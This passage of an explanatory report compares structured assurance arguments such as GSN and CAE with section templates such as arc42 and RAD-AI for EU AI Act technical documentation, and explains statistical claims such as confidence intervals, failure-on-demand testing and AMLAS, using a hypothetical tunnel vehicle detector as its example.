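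A contract records how a goal in one module supports a goal in another. Its author has to match the goals, check that their contexts are compatible, confirm that the cited elements exist and judge whether the support is sufficient. In SCSC's example of a failed contract, a goal must hold seven days a week but its supporting goal holds only from Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid even if the weekday evidence is excellent. Such mismatches are probably harder to spot with learned components, because two companies can both write "night" and mean quite different lighting.

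### Recording confidence and challenges

An assurance claim point is a small black square on a link, or on an element that refers to a document. It directs the reader to a separate argument for trusting that link or document. This keeps the main argument about hazards free of side issues, such as whether the testers were competent.

SCSC's example is a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument refers to the pump's design documentation. One claim point concerns whether the documentation is trustworthy, and another whether it is the right document to cite, since a patient might have altered the pump. The confidence argument even covers faults in the designers' word processor. SCSC dismisses these because nobody has reported any and tests of the finished pump would probably reveal a resulting error. An author could extend the confidence argument almost indefinitely, so somebody has to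 decide which links deserve the effort.

The dialectic extension, new in version 3, lets people record objections on the diagram. These objections, called defeaters, are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A dashed arrow runs from the objection to its target, and a cross over the target shows that the objection has succeeded. Suppose a colleague challenges the goal about night-time detection with an incident log showing that the detector missed a black van. The provider crosses out the goal. If it later turns out that the van never stopped, the provider can challenge the objection, cross it out and restore the goal.

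Reviewers need to identify which part of the diagram an objection applies to. In SCSC's example, someone argues that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is doing 80 miles per hour. If the car is on a private road, the evidence about its speed still holds but no longer supports the conclusion.

When an objection defeats one of several supporting goals, no rule determines whether the goal above is also defeated or only weakened. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and recommends that authors write down their reasons. A finished diagram can also include some defeaters that the author has accepted as remaining doubts.

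### Toulmin's model, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and SACM

GSN's creators drew heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958. Toulmin divided a single step of everyday argument into six parts. Someone makes a claim and supports it with data. A warrant is the general rule that allows the step from the data to the claim, and backing supports that rule. A qualifier, such as "presumably", shows how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal states the exceptions.

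In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the backing is the relevant law. The claim presumably holds unless, for instance, both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

Toulmin's claim corresponds to a GSN goal, and his data to the goals or solutions underneath. GSN's dialectic extension can represent rebuttals. The warrant has no exact equivalent, because it is a statement that can be false, whereas a GSN strategy only describes the step. To state a warrant in GSN, an author has to write it as a goal or an assumption, or put it in a separate confidence argument. Core GSN also has no qualifier, so the arrows don't show whether the author considers a step certain or only plausible. GSN is better suited to long arguments, though, because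 it shows how dozens of steps fit together, while Toulmin's layout shows only one.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London consultancy Adelard, has three basic elements, compared with GSN's six. The argument node sits between a claim and its support and records why the support is enough, which makes it closer to Toulmin's warrant than a GSN strategy. Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova later proposed a small set of standard building blocks for CAE, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. Each block includes a side condition that must hold for the step to work. For example, if the provider splits a claim about the tunnel into claims about each lane, the lanes must make up the whole road.

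People use the word "argument" in different ways. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example claim that an AI system is sufficiently robust. The argument for it is that the developers trained the system on deliberately difficult examples. In GSN, that statement about training would be a goal, because it is true or false and needs evidence. The example would still need to explain why such training makes a system robust enough.

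The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data format that software tools can use to store and exchange assurance cases, including their claims, links and records of evidence. It comes from the Object Management Group, a consortium that sets software standards. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), SACM is based on concepts from GSN, and SCSC has published a model of how the two correspond. A provider could therefore draw an argument in GSN and hand it to an assessor who uses a different tool.

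### What the notation does not check

SCSC explicitly states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true. Software can check a diagram for loops, unsupported goals and unconnected evidence, but it can't determine from the arrows whether the supporting goals are enough. A diagram that supported "the system is safe" with "the sky is blue", an example SCSC uses, would follow all the rules about shapes and links.

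This limits one premise in favour of an argument-structured file, namely that a structured argument exposes missing reasons. GSN's marker for unsupported claims applies only to claims that someone wrote down, so it cannot reveal a claim that nobody thought of. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says in its guidance that reviewers find it harder to identify what an argument omits than to review what it contains.

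GSN's users also disagree about how strong a step should be. A step is deductive if the truth of the supporting claims guarantees the conclusion, and inductive if it only makes the conclusion more likely. SCSC's definition of a link between goals sounds deductive, since the truth of the lower goals is "sufficient to establish" the truth of the higher one. But SCSC tells reviewers that assurance arguments are generally inductive and that nobody can establish their conclusions with certainty.

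John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in a 2015 report that steps from one claim to another should be deductive. He accepts that the step from evidence to the lowest claims needs judgement. Bloomfield, who has since worked with him on a method called Assurance 2.0, takes a similar view. Their main reason is that an inductive step leaves a gap of unknown size between the supporting claims and the conclusion, so a reviewer can believe every supporting claim and still doubt the conclusion, with nothing on the page to explain why.

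Suppose one goal is "the detector finds 98% of stopped vehicles in the test footage" and the goal above it is "the detector finds at least 98% of stopped vehicles in this tunnel". The step from the lower goal to the higher one is inductive, because the tunnel may differ from the footage. To make it deductive, the provider has to add a further goal, that the detection rate in the tunnel will be at least as high as in the footage. The conclusion then follows, but the added goal is open to doubt and needs supporting evidence.

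Deductive steps also limit how doubt can accumulate. If a set of claims together guarantees a conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false:

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(claim 1 false) + P(claim 2 false) + … + P(claim n false)

If a deductive step rests on four claims that each have a 1% chance of being false, its conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being false. An inductive step has no such limit, because its conclusion could be false even if all four claims were true.

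The reply is that this moves the doubt without reducing it. In the control-system example, an author could try to make the hazard branch deductive by treating "all hazards have been identified" as a goal instead of an assumption, but no evidence could prove that goal. Nobody can reliably estimate its probability either, so the formula can't be applied. A tidy deduction might even make a reader overconfident. SCSC adds that someone can in theory always find a new fact that defeats an inductive step, and advises reviewers not to chase "an unattainable deductive argument".

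Rushby and Bloomfield can accept most of this, since they aim to make the doubt visible to reviewers. The added goal about the tunnel is hard to support, but from it the provider learns what to investigate and an assessor learns what to ask about. The deductive standard is therefore a useful drafting exercise even for someone who thinks it unattainable. For each step, the author asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, and records the answer as a goal or an assumption.

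## Documentation by section: arc42, RAD-AI and other templates

The author of a GSN diagram decides which claims to make, whereas a section template gives the author a fixed set of headings to fill in. Such a template is the obvious way to write an Annex IV file. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) calls Annex IV itself "a primary template", although the annex describes most of its contents only at a high level. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, divides the annex into twelve sections and lists the contents of each. AESIA also tells providers to keep a central inventory of all the documents.

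If a provider has filled in every section, a reader can find something on each topic but cannot yet tell whether it is true or whether it is enough.

### arc42 and C4

arc42 is a template for describing the architecture of a software system, meaning its parts and how they fit together. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *RAD-AI*, describe it as widely adopted in European industry. It has twelve sections, which the provider of the tunnel detector might fill like this:

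1. Introduction and goals: what the detector is for.
2. Constraints: limits on the design, such as the cameras already in the tunnel.
3. Context and scope: what the detector exchanges with the cameras, the signals and the control room.
4. Solution strategy: the basic approach, here a neural network that analyses video.
5. Building block view: the parts of the software.
6. Runtime view: what those parts do, step by step, when a car stops.
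7. Deployment view: which computers run which parts.
8. Cross-cutting concepts: matters that affect several parts, such as security.
9. Architecture decisions: the important choices and the reasons for them.
10. Quality requirements: for example, how quickly the lane must close.
11. Risks and technical debt: known problems, including shortcuts that will make later work harder.
12. Glossary.

The C4 model is a set of diagrams at four levels of detail, and many teams use it alongside arc42. The system context diagram shows the detector as a single box between the cameras, the signals and the control room. The container diagram shows the separately running programs and databases inside that box. The component diagram shows the parts of one of those programs, and the last level shows its code. AESIA recommends C4 for the part of the Annex IV file that describes the system's architecture.

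Larsen and Moghaddam argue that both frameworks assume deterministic parts, by which they mean code modules with stable, well-defined interfaces. A trained network can also be deterministic, in that it can give the same answer every time it is given the same image. But engineers have no specification of which images it will get right, so they can only state how often it is right. Its behaviour can also get worse when the traffic changes, even if nobody has touched the code, and the provider may retrain it on a different schedule from other software updates. Neither framework has a dedicated place to record these facts.

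Rausch and Wittek (2026) give a milder diagnosis in *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4*. They call the frameworks "largely technology-agnostic", and they adapted C4 to three industrial systems built from cooperating AI agents. An arc42 author can write about drift under cross-cutting concepts, but may forget to because the template has no heading for it.

### What RAD-AI adds

RAD-AI provides the missing headings by extending seven sections of arc42 and adding one. A team can therefore keep its existing documentation and adopt the additions one at a time.

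| Addition | arc42 section it extends | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
| AI boundary delineation | Context and scope | Where probabilistic outputs enter the system, with a contract for each crossing |
| Model registry view | Building block view | Each model's version, training data, settings, acceptance threshold, owner and last retraining date |
| Data pipeline view | Runtime view | The path of the data from collection to feedback, with a check, a threshold and an action on failure at each stage |
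| Responsible AI concepts | Cross-cutting concepts | For each AI component, how the team measures and monitors fairness, explainability, human oversight, privacy and safety |
| AI decision records | Architecture decisions | The usual record of a choice, plus seven fields on matters such as alternative models, data and bias |
| AI quality scenarios | Quality requirements | A trigger, such as a shift in the input data, and the response required by a deadline |
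| AI debt register | Risks and technical debt | Problems typical of machine learning, such as hidden feedback loops, with an owner and an estimate of the work needed |
| Operational AI view | None (new section) | Monitoring, retraining, release of new versions and return to old ones |

RAD-AI also makes three additions to C4. The first is a set of labels that distinguish AI components, such as a model or a person who checks its output, from other boxes in a diagram. The second is an overlay that traces data from its source to the model that uses it. The third is a diagram that separates the deterministic parts of a system from the rest. At each boundary, it shows the expected confidence, the fallback and how performance degrades.

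Larsen and Moghaddam use an invented city transport network to show what these additions can reveal. Its safety monitor gradually becomes less accurate and raises false alarms, and a separate route planner then sends passengers on needless detours. The data overlay lets a reader follow the error from one system to the other, while an ordinary C4 diagram shows only two connected boxes.

### A contract for the tunnel detector

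The boundary contract is the most useful of the additions for a safety component. It has four parts, and for the crossing between the neural network and the lane signals they might read:

- **Output type:** categorical, either "stopped vehicle" or "no stopped vehicle".
- **Confidence:** the network finds at least 98% of stopped vehicles and, in 95% of those cases, does so within five seconds.
- **Update frequency:** the provider replaces the network at most twice a year.
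- **Fallback:** if a camera fails, the system alerts the control room and staff watch that stretch of road through the neighbouring cameras.

Somebody could test the second line and find it false, which makes it much closer to a GSN goal than most of what Annex IV requires. But the contract has no field for the evidence behind the 98% or for why 98% is enough.

The choice of measure also needs care. In their own example of a confidence entry, Larsen and Moghaddam use precision, which would be dangerous as the only measure here:

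precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

recall = correct alarms ÷ all stopped vehicles

Suppose 100 vehicles stop, and the detector finds 50 of them with no false alarms. Its precision is 50 ÷ 50, or 100%, and its recall is 50 ÷ 100, or 50%. A provider could complete the template by entering only the 100% precision figure in the confidence field. Under point 4 of Annex IV, the provider would at least have to explain why that metric was appropriate.

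The fallback is also limited because it works only when the system detects a problem, such as a dead camera. If the network confidently classifies a stopped van as empty road, nothing triggers the fallback.

### Six practitioners and two platforms

Larsen and Moghaddam divided the contents of Annex IV into ten categories and asked six experienced software architects to score four formats against them. A score of 0 meant the format had no section for the requirement, 1 meant it had a section without AI-specific detail, and 2 meant a dedicated section covered it. The table gives the most common score in each category. The totals are averages across the six architects, so they differ slightly from the column sums.

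| Category | Where RAD-AI puts it | arc42 | C4 | Extended arc42 | Extended C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | Goals, context, AI boundary | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| System elements and development | Building blocks, model registry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Design and architecture | Building block, runtime and deployment views, AI labels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data governance | Data pipeline view, data overlay | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
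| Training methods | AI decision records and separate documents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk management | Risks and technical debt, AI debt register | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lifecycle changes | Model registry, operational view | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Performance metrics | Quality scenarios, boundary diagram | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | Responsible AI concepts, human-in-the-loop label | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
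| Post-market monitoring | Operational view | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average total out of 20** | | 7.3 (36%) | 5.2 (26%) | 18.5 (93%) | 14.6 (73%) |

The architects largely agreed with one another, with a kappa of about 0.68. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

Larsen and Moghaddam say explicitly that the scores, including the 93%, measure whether a format has structured support for a requirement, not whether the resulting document would satisfy the law. For example, extended arc42 gets full marks for risk management because it has a risk section and a register of technical debt. But the risk management that Article 9 requires is about harm to people, such as a driver hitting a car that the detector missed. The risk section has room for that danger, but the score doesn't measure whether a document covers it.

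The ten categories also omit cybersecurity and point 7 of Annex IV, which covers harmonised standards and the alternatives to them. Providers currently have the most to explain under point 7, so a score that included it might have been lower.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge further weaknesses. Six people is a small sample, and dividing the annex differently could change the scores. The design is also circular, because they used the same list of gaps to build RAD-AI and to test it. They are planning a study in which 10 to 15 architects document real systems. They presented RAD-AI as a way to meet the August 2026 deadline, which the EU has since postponed, so there is time for a better test.

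A second test checked ten AI-specific concerns against public descriptions of two large machine-learning platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Netflix's Metaflow. Standard arc42 and C4 could fully record none of the ten for either company and could partly record two. RAD-AI could fully record eight and partly record the other two. For example, Uber's drift-detection system cut the time needed to notice drift from 45 days to 2, but the standard runtime view had no place to record that system.

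Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that the gaps come from the frameworks rather than from any one industry. That is plausible, but the matching totals are weaker evidence than they seem because RAD-AI's designers also did the checking. The public descriptions also may not reflect the companies' internal documents.

### Model cards, datasheets, TechOps and AI Cards

Machine-learning researchers developed their own templates before the Act. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a short account of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Gebru and colleagues published a datasheet format in 2021 with set questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and maintenance. Golpayegani and colleagues cite a comparison of six widely used formats that found most covered data well but left out technical information about the AI system. For example, a model card could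 describe the tunnel's network well without mentioning the lane signals.

In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) address this with three linked templates, for data, models and applications. Each team documents its own part and refers to the others, and each version of a document stays unchanged so that people can later reconstruct what was known at the time. One worked example, which resembles the tunnel detector, is a system that analyses live video of a construction site and raises an alert when someone lacks protective equipment or enters a danger zone.

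In another example, they documented a network that traces people's silhouettes in photographs for a clothing retailer. It performed worse for some body shapes, although its average error for those shapes was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. Lucaj and colleagues still advise developers to test the whole system, because small errors can grow in later steps. This is good reasoning about evidence, and it fits in a template, but a less careful author could have filled the same section with error rates alone.

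Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 practitioners. Many of those without legal training did not know what the Act requires, and seven interviewees worried that such comprehensive templates would overwhelm someone with a single task. Two developers could not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Lucaj and colleagues explained that these settings can affect bias, and they added similar explanations to the templates. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) point out that the Act does not require providers to disclose hyperparameters. As with DO-178C, people cannot tell whether they need a heading unless they know the reason for it.

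AI Cards summarize the full file for people who will never read it. Each card has nine sections: general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risk profile, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certification. A machine-readable version lets software search the cards, for instance to check whether a provider has listed any measure against discrimination, though not whether the measure works.

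In a survey, 23 postgraduate students of data protection, law and AI gave the cards an average usability score of 66.3 out of 100. Their suggested additions included the system's limitations and details of its tests, such as dates. These are the facts a reader would most need to judge the quality section, where Golpayegani and colleagues propose a chart of properties such as accuracy and robustness.

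### Present or absent

To study what happens when people try to fill in Annex IV, Sovrano and colleagues turned a 2021 draft of the annex and some related articles into 65 yes-or-no questions about whether specific information is present. The final text of the Act would need six more. They used IBM's public tutorials to assemble two draft files, one for a system that approves credit and one for a system that predicts medical costs. By their count, the first file lacked 54% of the required information and the second lacked 49%, and neither mentioned a risk management system.

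The researchers wrote the drafts themselves and used AI tools to look for gaps. The best tool, DoXpert, retrieved relevant passages and passed them to GPT-4. It answered 82% and 83% of the questions correctly on the two drafts, compared with 69% and 71% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-3.5 scored about 50% because it approved nearly everything. The models dated from June 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to today's tools. After the researchers filled the gaps, the credit file was 21 pages long, up from 10.

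Three legal experts then answered the same 65 questions about the finished files. They disagreed on 22% of the questions for the credit system and 32% for the medical one, mostly over how much detail was enough. For example, one file attributed the system to "a dedicated team of data scientists" without naming anyone. Two experts decided that this did not identify the people responsible, and the third decided that it did.

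Checking whether documentation is present can also require judging whether it is sufficient. For example, the first item in the compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether the documentation is clear and comprehensive and includes every element in Annex IV. Two honest people could easily give different answers. The six architects who scored RAD-AI had an easier task because they judged only whether a format had a suitable section, not whether anyone had filled it in properly.

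### Two files for one tunnel

Suppose two companies offer detectors for the same short tunnel, which is open day and night. Both fill in every section of RAD-AI and report that their detector found 98 of 100 stopped vehicles. The first company tested on footage from all hours. The second used only footage recorded between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., so its detector was never tested on finding a dark car among headlights.

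An official with both files open can look up the test data under the same heading in each and notice the difference within minutes. This advantage depends on the second company having recorded the hours. If it wrote only "4,000 clips from tunnel cameras", the section is still filled in, but the official can't see the difference.

With only the second file, the official has to compare the opening hours in the description of the intended purpose with the recording times, which are many pages away with the test data. The official also has to know that lighting affects cameras and decide whether the gap matters. No heading prompts either the company or the official to do this. The boundary contract doesn't help, because both companies can write the same 98% in it.

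Daytime footage might be good enough. In a long tunnel where every camera is far from the entrances, lamps give much the same light at noon and at midnight. A careful company might have checked this, and measured the effect of headlights separately, before deciding to skip the night recordings, while a careless one might have forgotten about them. The two companies' files look the same unless the careful company chooses to include its reasoning.

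The designers of a template could add a heading for operating conditions that the tests did not cover. That would fix this case and probably improve most Annex IV files. But they can add such a heading only after somebody has thought of the problem, and a general heading still leaves the company to decide which conditions to mention. In an argument-structured file, the company would have to claim that the test footage represents the tunnel, and a reader could challenge that claim directly.

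### What templates do well

Supporters of a fixed list value it because files are easy to compare and cheap to produce. The legal experts' disagreements suggest that comparing files helps more with finding information than with judging it. For example, a thin account of human oversight is harder to recognise than a missing declaration of conformity, which anyone would notice.

A company that already uses arc42 can reduce the initial work by starting with RAD-AI's boundary contracts and model registry and adding the rest later. Teams can keep TechOps files in the same version-control system as their code, and software can fill in some fields automatically. But Lucaj and colleagues admit that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain.

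Language models make writing the documentation even less work. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models assess compliance with the Act, also used a model to write the documentation, from a short description of a system and a chosen level of compliance. This helps an honest provider with good test results, but it also means that a well-written section is now weak evidence that anyone did the engineering work.

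### Reasons inside a template

Some templates already require reasons. Larsen and Moghaddam give an example of an AI decision record for a bus route planning service. The team chose a model based on decision trees over a neural network because a public service must be able to explain its predictions. The record lists the rejected models, the 2.1 million trips in the training data, and the drawback the team accepted, which was weaker handling of sequences. It also commits the team to retraining the model if its average error stays above 5.5 minutes for three days in a row.

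AESIA requires something similar for trade-offs. In its example, a system for granting public aid might wrongly reject a family in need. The provider accepts slightly more wrongful approvals to make that less likely, and records the reason and the consequences. The tunnel detector's provider could use the same format to explain how it balanced missed vehicles against false alarms.

These records make a file much better than a bare inventory because they explain why a team preferred one option to the others. A provider who later writes an argument can reuse them. However, they do not establish that the chosen option is safe enough. A provider can compare three networks and choose the best for good reasons, even though it fails to detect a black van at night.

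## What can be claimed about a component that learns from data

If the tunnel detector misses a black van at night, its provider cannot look for a faulty line of code, because no line contains a rule about black vans. The network's behaviour comes from training, so the provider has to support claims about it mostly with statistics. Those claims are usually weaker than claims about ordinary code and need more careful wording.

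### From requirement to code to test

Developers of safety-critical software normally write down what each part must do, write the code and test it against the requirement. The controller for the tunnel's signals fits this method. One requirement is that the signal shows a red cross within five seconds of an alarm. A particular function implements this requirement, and a particular test checks it. If the test fails, an engineer reads the function, corrects it and runs the test again.

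Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for the neural network, because nobody can list all the patterns of pixels that amount to a stopped vehicle. The provider trains the network on labelled examples instead. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and what they have managed to specify the "semantic gap". It acknowledges that leaving the requirements implicit in the data is part of machine learning's appeal, but this causes trouble with rare events such as accidents. The tunnel footage might contain thousands of ordinary cars but no overturned caravan, and no written rule covers the omission.

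The network also has no single part that an engineer can repair, because the same numbers, set during training, process vans and motorcycles by day and by night. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) call such behaviour non-separable in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (homologation is the official approval of a product type). The provider can add footage of black vans and retrain the network, but this may also change how it handles white cars, so all the earlier test results are in doubt.

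A test result also holds only for data like the test data. A network can overfit, meaning that it fits its training footage so closely that it does badly on new footage. Testing on footage kept out of training reveals overfitting, but only if that footage resembles what the cameras will record in use.

Ordinary software shares this last limitation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that tests predict it only if they are statistically representative of real use. But engineers can also read ordinary code and compare it with its specification. With a learned component, they have much less other evidence to rely on if the tests were unrepresentative.

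### What 380 out of 400 supports

A claim about a learned component needs a measured rate, a confidence level, the operating conditions and an assumption that the test data represent those conditions. Suppose the provider tests the detector on 400 recorded stops and it finds 380 of them, or 95%. A different 400 stops would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the provider should report a range. One good method is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

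centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.95), n is the number of stops (400) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The centre is 0.946 and the margin 0.022, which gives a range of about 92.4% to 96.7%. The provider could then write:

> With 95% confidence, the detector finds between 92.4% and 96.7% of the vehicles that stop in the tunnel under operating conditions issue 2, assuming the 400 recorded stops are representative of such stops.

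A 95% confidence level means that if the provider repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges the method produced would contain the true rate.

This result shows that the detector does not meet the goal of finding at least 98% of stopped vehicles, since the whole range lies below 98%. Even a score of 98 out of 100 would not have shown that it met the goal, because the range would then be 93.0% to 99.4%. The provider has to improve the detector or lower the goal.

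Suppose 40 of the 400 stops involved motorcycles, and the detector found 38 of them. The rate is again 95%, but the range is now 83.5% to 98.6%, so the detector might be missing one motorcycle in six. At the same measured rate, the provider would need about 140 motorcycle stops to raise the lower end to 90%. Small samples are another reason to prefer Wilson's method, because the simplest textbook formula can produce impossible ranges for them, such as 88.2% to 101.8% for the motorcycles.

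More footage narrows the range without making the sample more representative. If the detector found 3,800 of 4,000 stops in daytime footage, the range would be only 94.3% to 95.6%, but the provider would still know nothing about its performance at night. The stops must also be independent. Twenty frames of one van count as a single stop, and twenty stops on one wet evening provide less evidence than twenty spread over a year.

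### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

For a system that acts only in an emergency, engineers often state the probability of failure on demand. A demand is any event that requires a response, which for the detector is a vehicle stopping in a lane. Suppose the tunnel's operator wants this probability to be at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

If the true probability of a miss is q, the chance that the detector passes N independent tests without one is (1 − q)^N. The provider needs enough tests that a detector with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

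(1 − 0.0001)^N = 0.05

N = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

A worse detector would be even less likely to pass. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the target probability. If staff parked a car in the closed tunnel for every test and each test took ten minutes, the tests would take about 208 days around the clock. Recorded or simulated stops would be much quicker, but the provider would have to show that they were realistic.

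The formula no longer applies once the detector misses a stop. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain that after a failure, engineers have to correct the software and test it again from the beginning. Correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, so the count of failure-free tests goes back to zero each time. The detector is far from this stage, because missing 20 stops in 400 is about 500 times the permitted rate.

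The formula rests on three assumptions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. The mix of tests must match the mix of demands in real use, the tests must be independent, and every failure must be reliably detected. The last two are fairly easy to satisfy in a nuclear reactor, because the protection system resets after each shutdown and should respond to every simulated emergency by shutting the reactor down. Failures are harder to detect in the tunnel, because people have to label the footage and may disagree about whether a lorry crawling in a queue has stopped.

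The mix of tests can greatly change the failure probability they support. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five classes of demand, which supports a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Only six tests come from the rarest class, which the engineers expected to make up 0.2% of demands. If its real share were 10.2%, the same tests would support only about 1 in 25. With 300 extra tests of that class, the results would have supported about 1 in 450. Motorcycles could become such a class for the tunnel if the operator of a nearby bridge banned them.

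### Sizewell B and the limits of testing

Sizewell B is a British nuclear power station whose protection system shuts down the reactor in an emergency. According to a 1991 parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the primary protection system was to use computers and the secondary one was not. The minister said the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case.

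As part of an independent check, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that the primary system would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. By the formula above, 5,000 tests without a failure support this claim with more than 99% confidence. The target for the whole protection system was at most one failure in 10 million demands (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). If the primary and secondary systems failed independently, the secondary one would have to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000. The engineers could therefore meet the target with a modest claim about software.

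A low failure probability is harder to justify for the tunnel detector than for the software at Sizewell. Sizewell's engineers knew which kinds of emergency to simulate and what the right response was, and they had a second system that worked differently. Even then, under UK nuclear guidance of the time, nobody could assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

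Littlewood and Strigini gave a general reason for such caution. On their analysis, if all that is known about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same length of time again before it fails. Engineers would therefore have to watch a program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing before it had an even chance of running for another billion. Aircraft makers face this difficulty because the rules for some critical equipment allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

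Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In test data from a military-style command and control program, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 units after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement required nearly twelve times as much total testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each remaining fault is harder to find and matters less.

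In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what anyone can claim about software depends on the system and the evidence. Some readers had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Cheaper computers, for example, have made very large simulated tests possible, but then the main doubt is whether the simulator and the method of judging each result are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also say they would now put more emphasis on confidence. An engineer should state both the failure rate and the level of confidence in it, and may have to accept a weaker claim to be more confident.

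They report that some practitioners they respect oppose using probabilities for design faults at all, because people are tempted to deceive themselves with the numbers. That is a risk with the detector, where "92.4%" depends on an assumption about the footage and looks more certain than that assumption is. But leaving the number out would not remove the uncertainty, and a reader who has the number can at least ask where it came from.

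### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for developing a learned component and its safety case together. Each of its six stages has a GSN pattern that the provider fills in. The method mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model, like the tunnel's network, learns from labelled examples and stops learning before release.

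1. Scoping. The provider starts from the safety requirements for the whole tunnel system and decides which of them the network must meet, allowing for help from staff and other equipment. Its share might be to report every vehicle that stops in a lane. The top claim in the pattern is that the component meets its share of the requirements in the defined environment. One branch below covers development and another covers deployment. The pattern assumes that the provider allocated the requirements correctly, because the argument for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

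2. Safety requirements. The provider translates these requirements into measurable ones, which must cover both performance and robustness to changes in the input. In one example, a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing becomes an accuracy of at least 93% in detecting people and an error of at most five pixels in locating them. The measures should reflect harm, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. The pattern claims that the measurable requirements are a valid translation and that the model meets them.

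3. Data management. The provider specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The people who collect the verification data try to break the model and hide the data from its developers, who might otherwise train it to pass those particular cases. The pattern claims that the data are sufficient, because the provider asked for the right data and the sets match what it asked for.

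4. Model learning. The developers choose a type of model, adjust its settings, test the candidates on the internal test data and record their reasons. The pattern claims that the development was sufficient. The support comes from the internal test results and from claims that the type of model, the settings and the process were appropriate.

5. Verification. People who are independent of the developers check the model against each measurable requirement, using the hidden data, mathematical proof or both. The pattern has a claim for each requirement, with the results underneath and a further claim that the checks were independent. The result of 380 out of 400 would go here. Proofs can be hard to interpret: if a network's answer provably stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06, the provider still knows little about how it copes with rain.

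6. Deployment. The provider installs the model on the real hardware, tests the complete system in realistic scenarios and plans a response to the errors it expects. The pattern claims that the requirements still hold after installation and will continue to hold in use. The second of these claims depends on monitoring and on an acceptable response when the monitoring reveals an error.

Following AMLAS would have exposed the problem at the company that tested only on daytime footage. At the data stage, the provider has to state which lighting conditions the data must cover, and then show that the data cover them or justify the gap.

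The method leaves some of the hardest reasoning to its users. The verification pattern includes a claim that the test platform and environment are close enough to the real ones, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop it. In their deployment example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of video frames, and the car relies on the majority result over several frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But a pedestrian who is too poorly lit to detect in one frame is usually too poorly lit in the next, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

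AMLAS also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and counts 34 separate items of safety evidence. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Sivakumar reports that the SMIRK project took about two years. Sivakumar's own thesis work applied only three of the six stages (scoping, safety requirements and deployment) to part of a self-driving vehicle. A small company with one product might reasonably do the same, but skipping the data and verification stages would remove much of the support for the product's detection rate.

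### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

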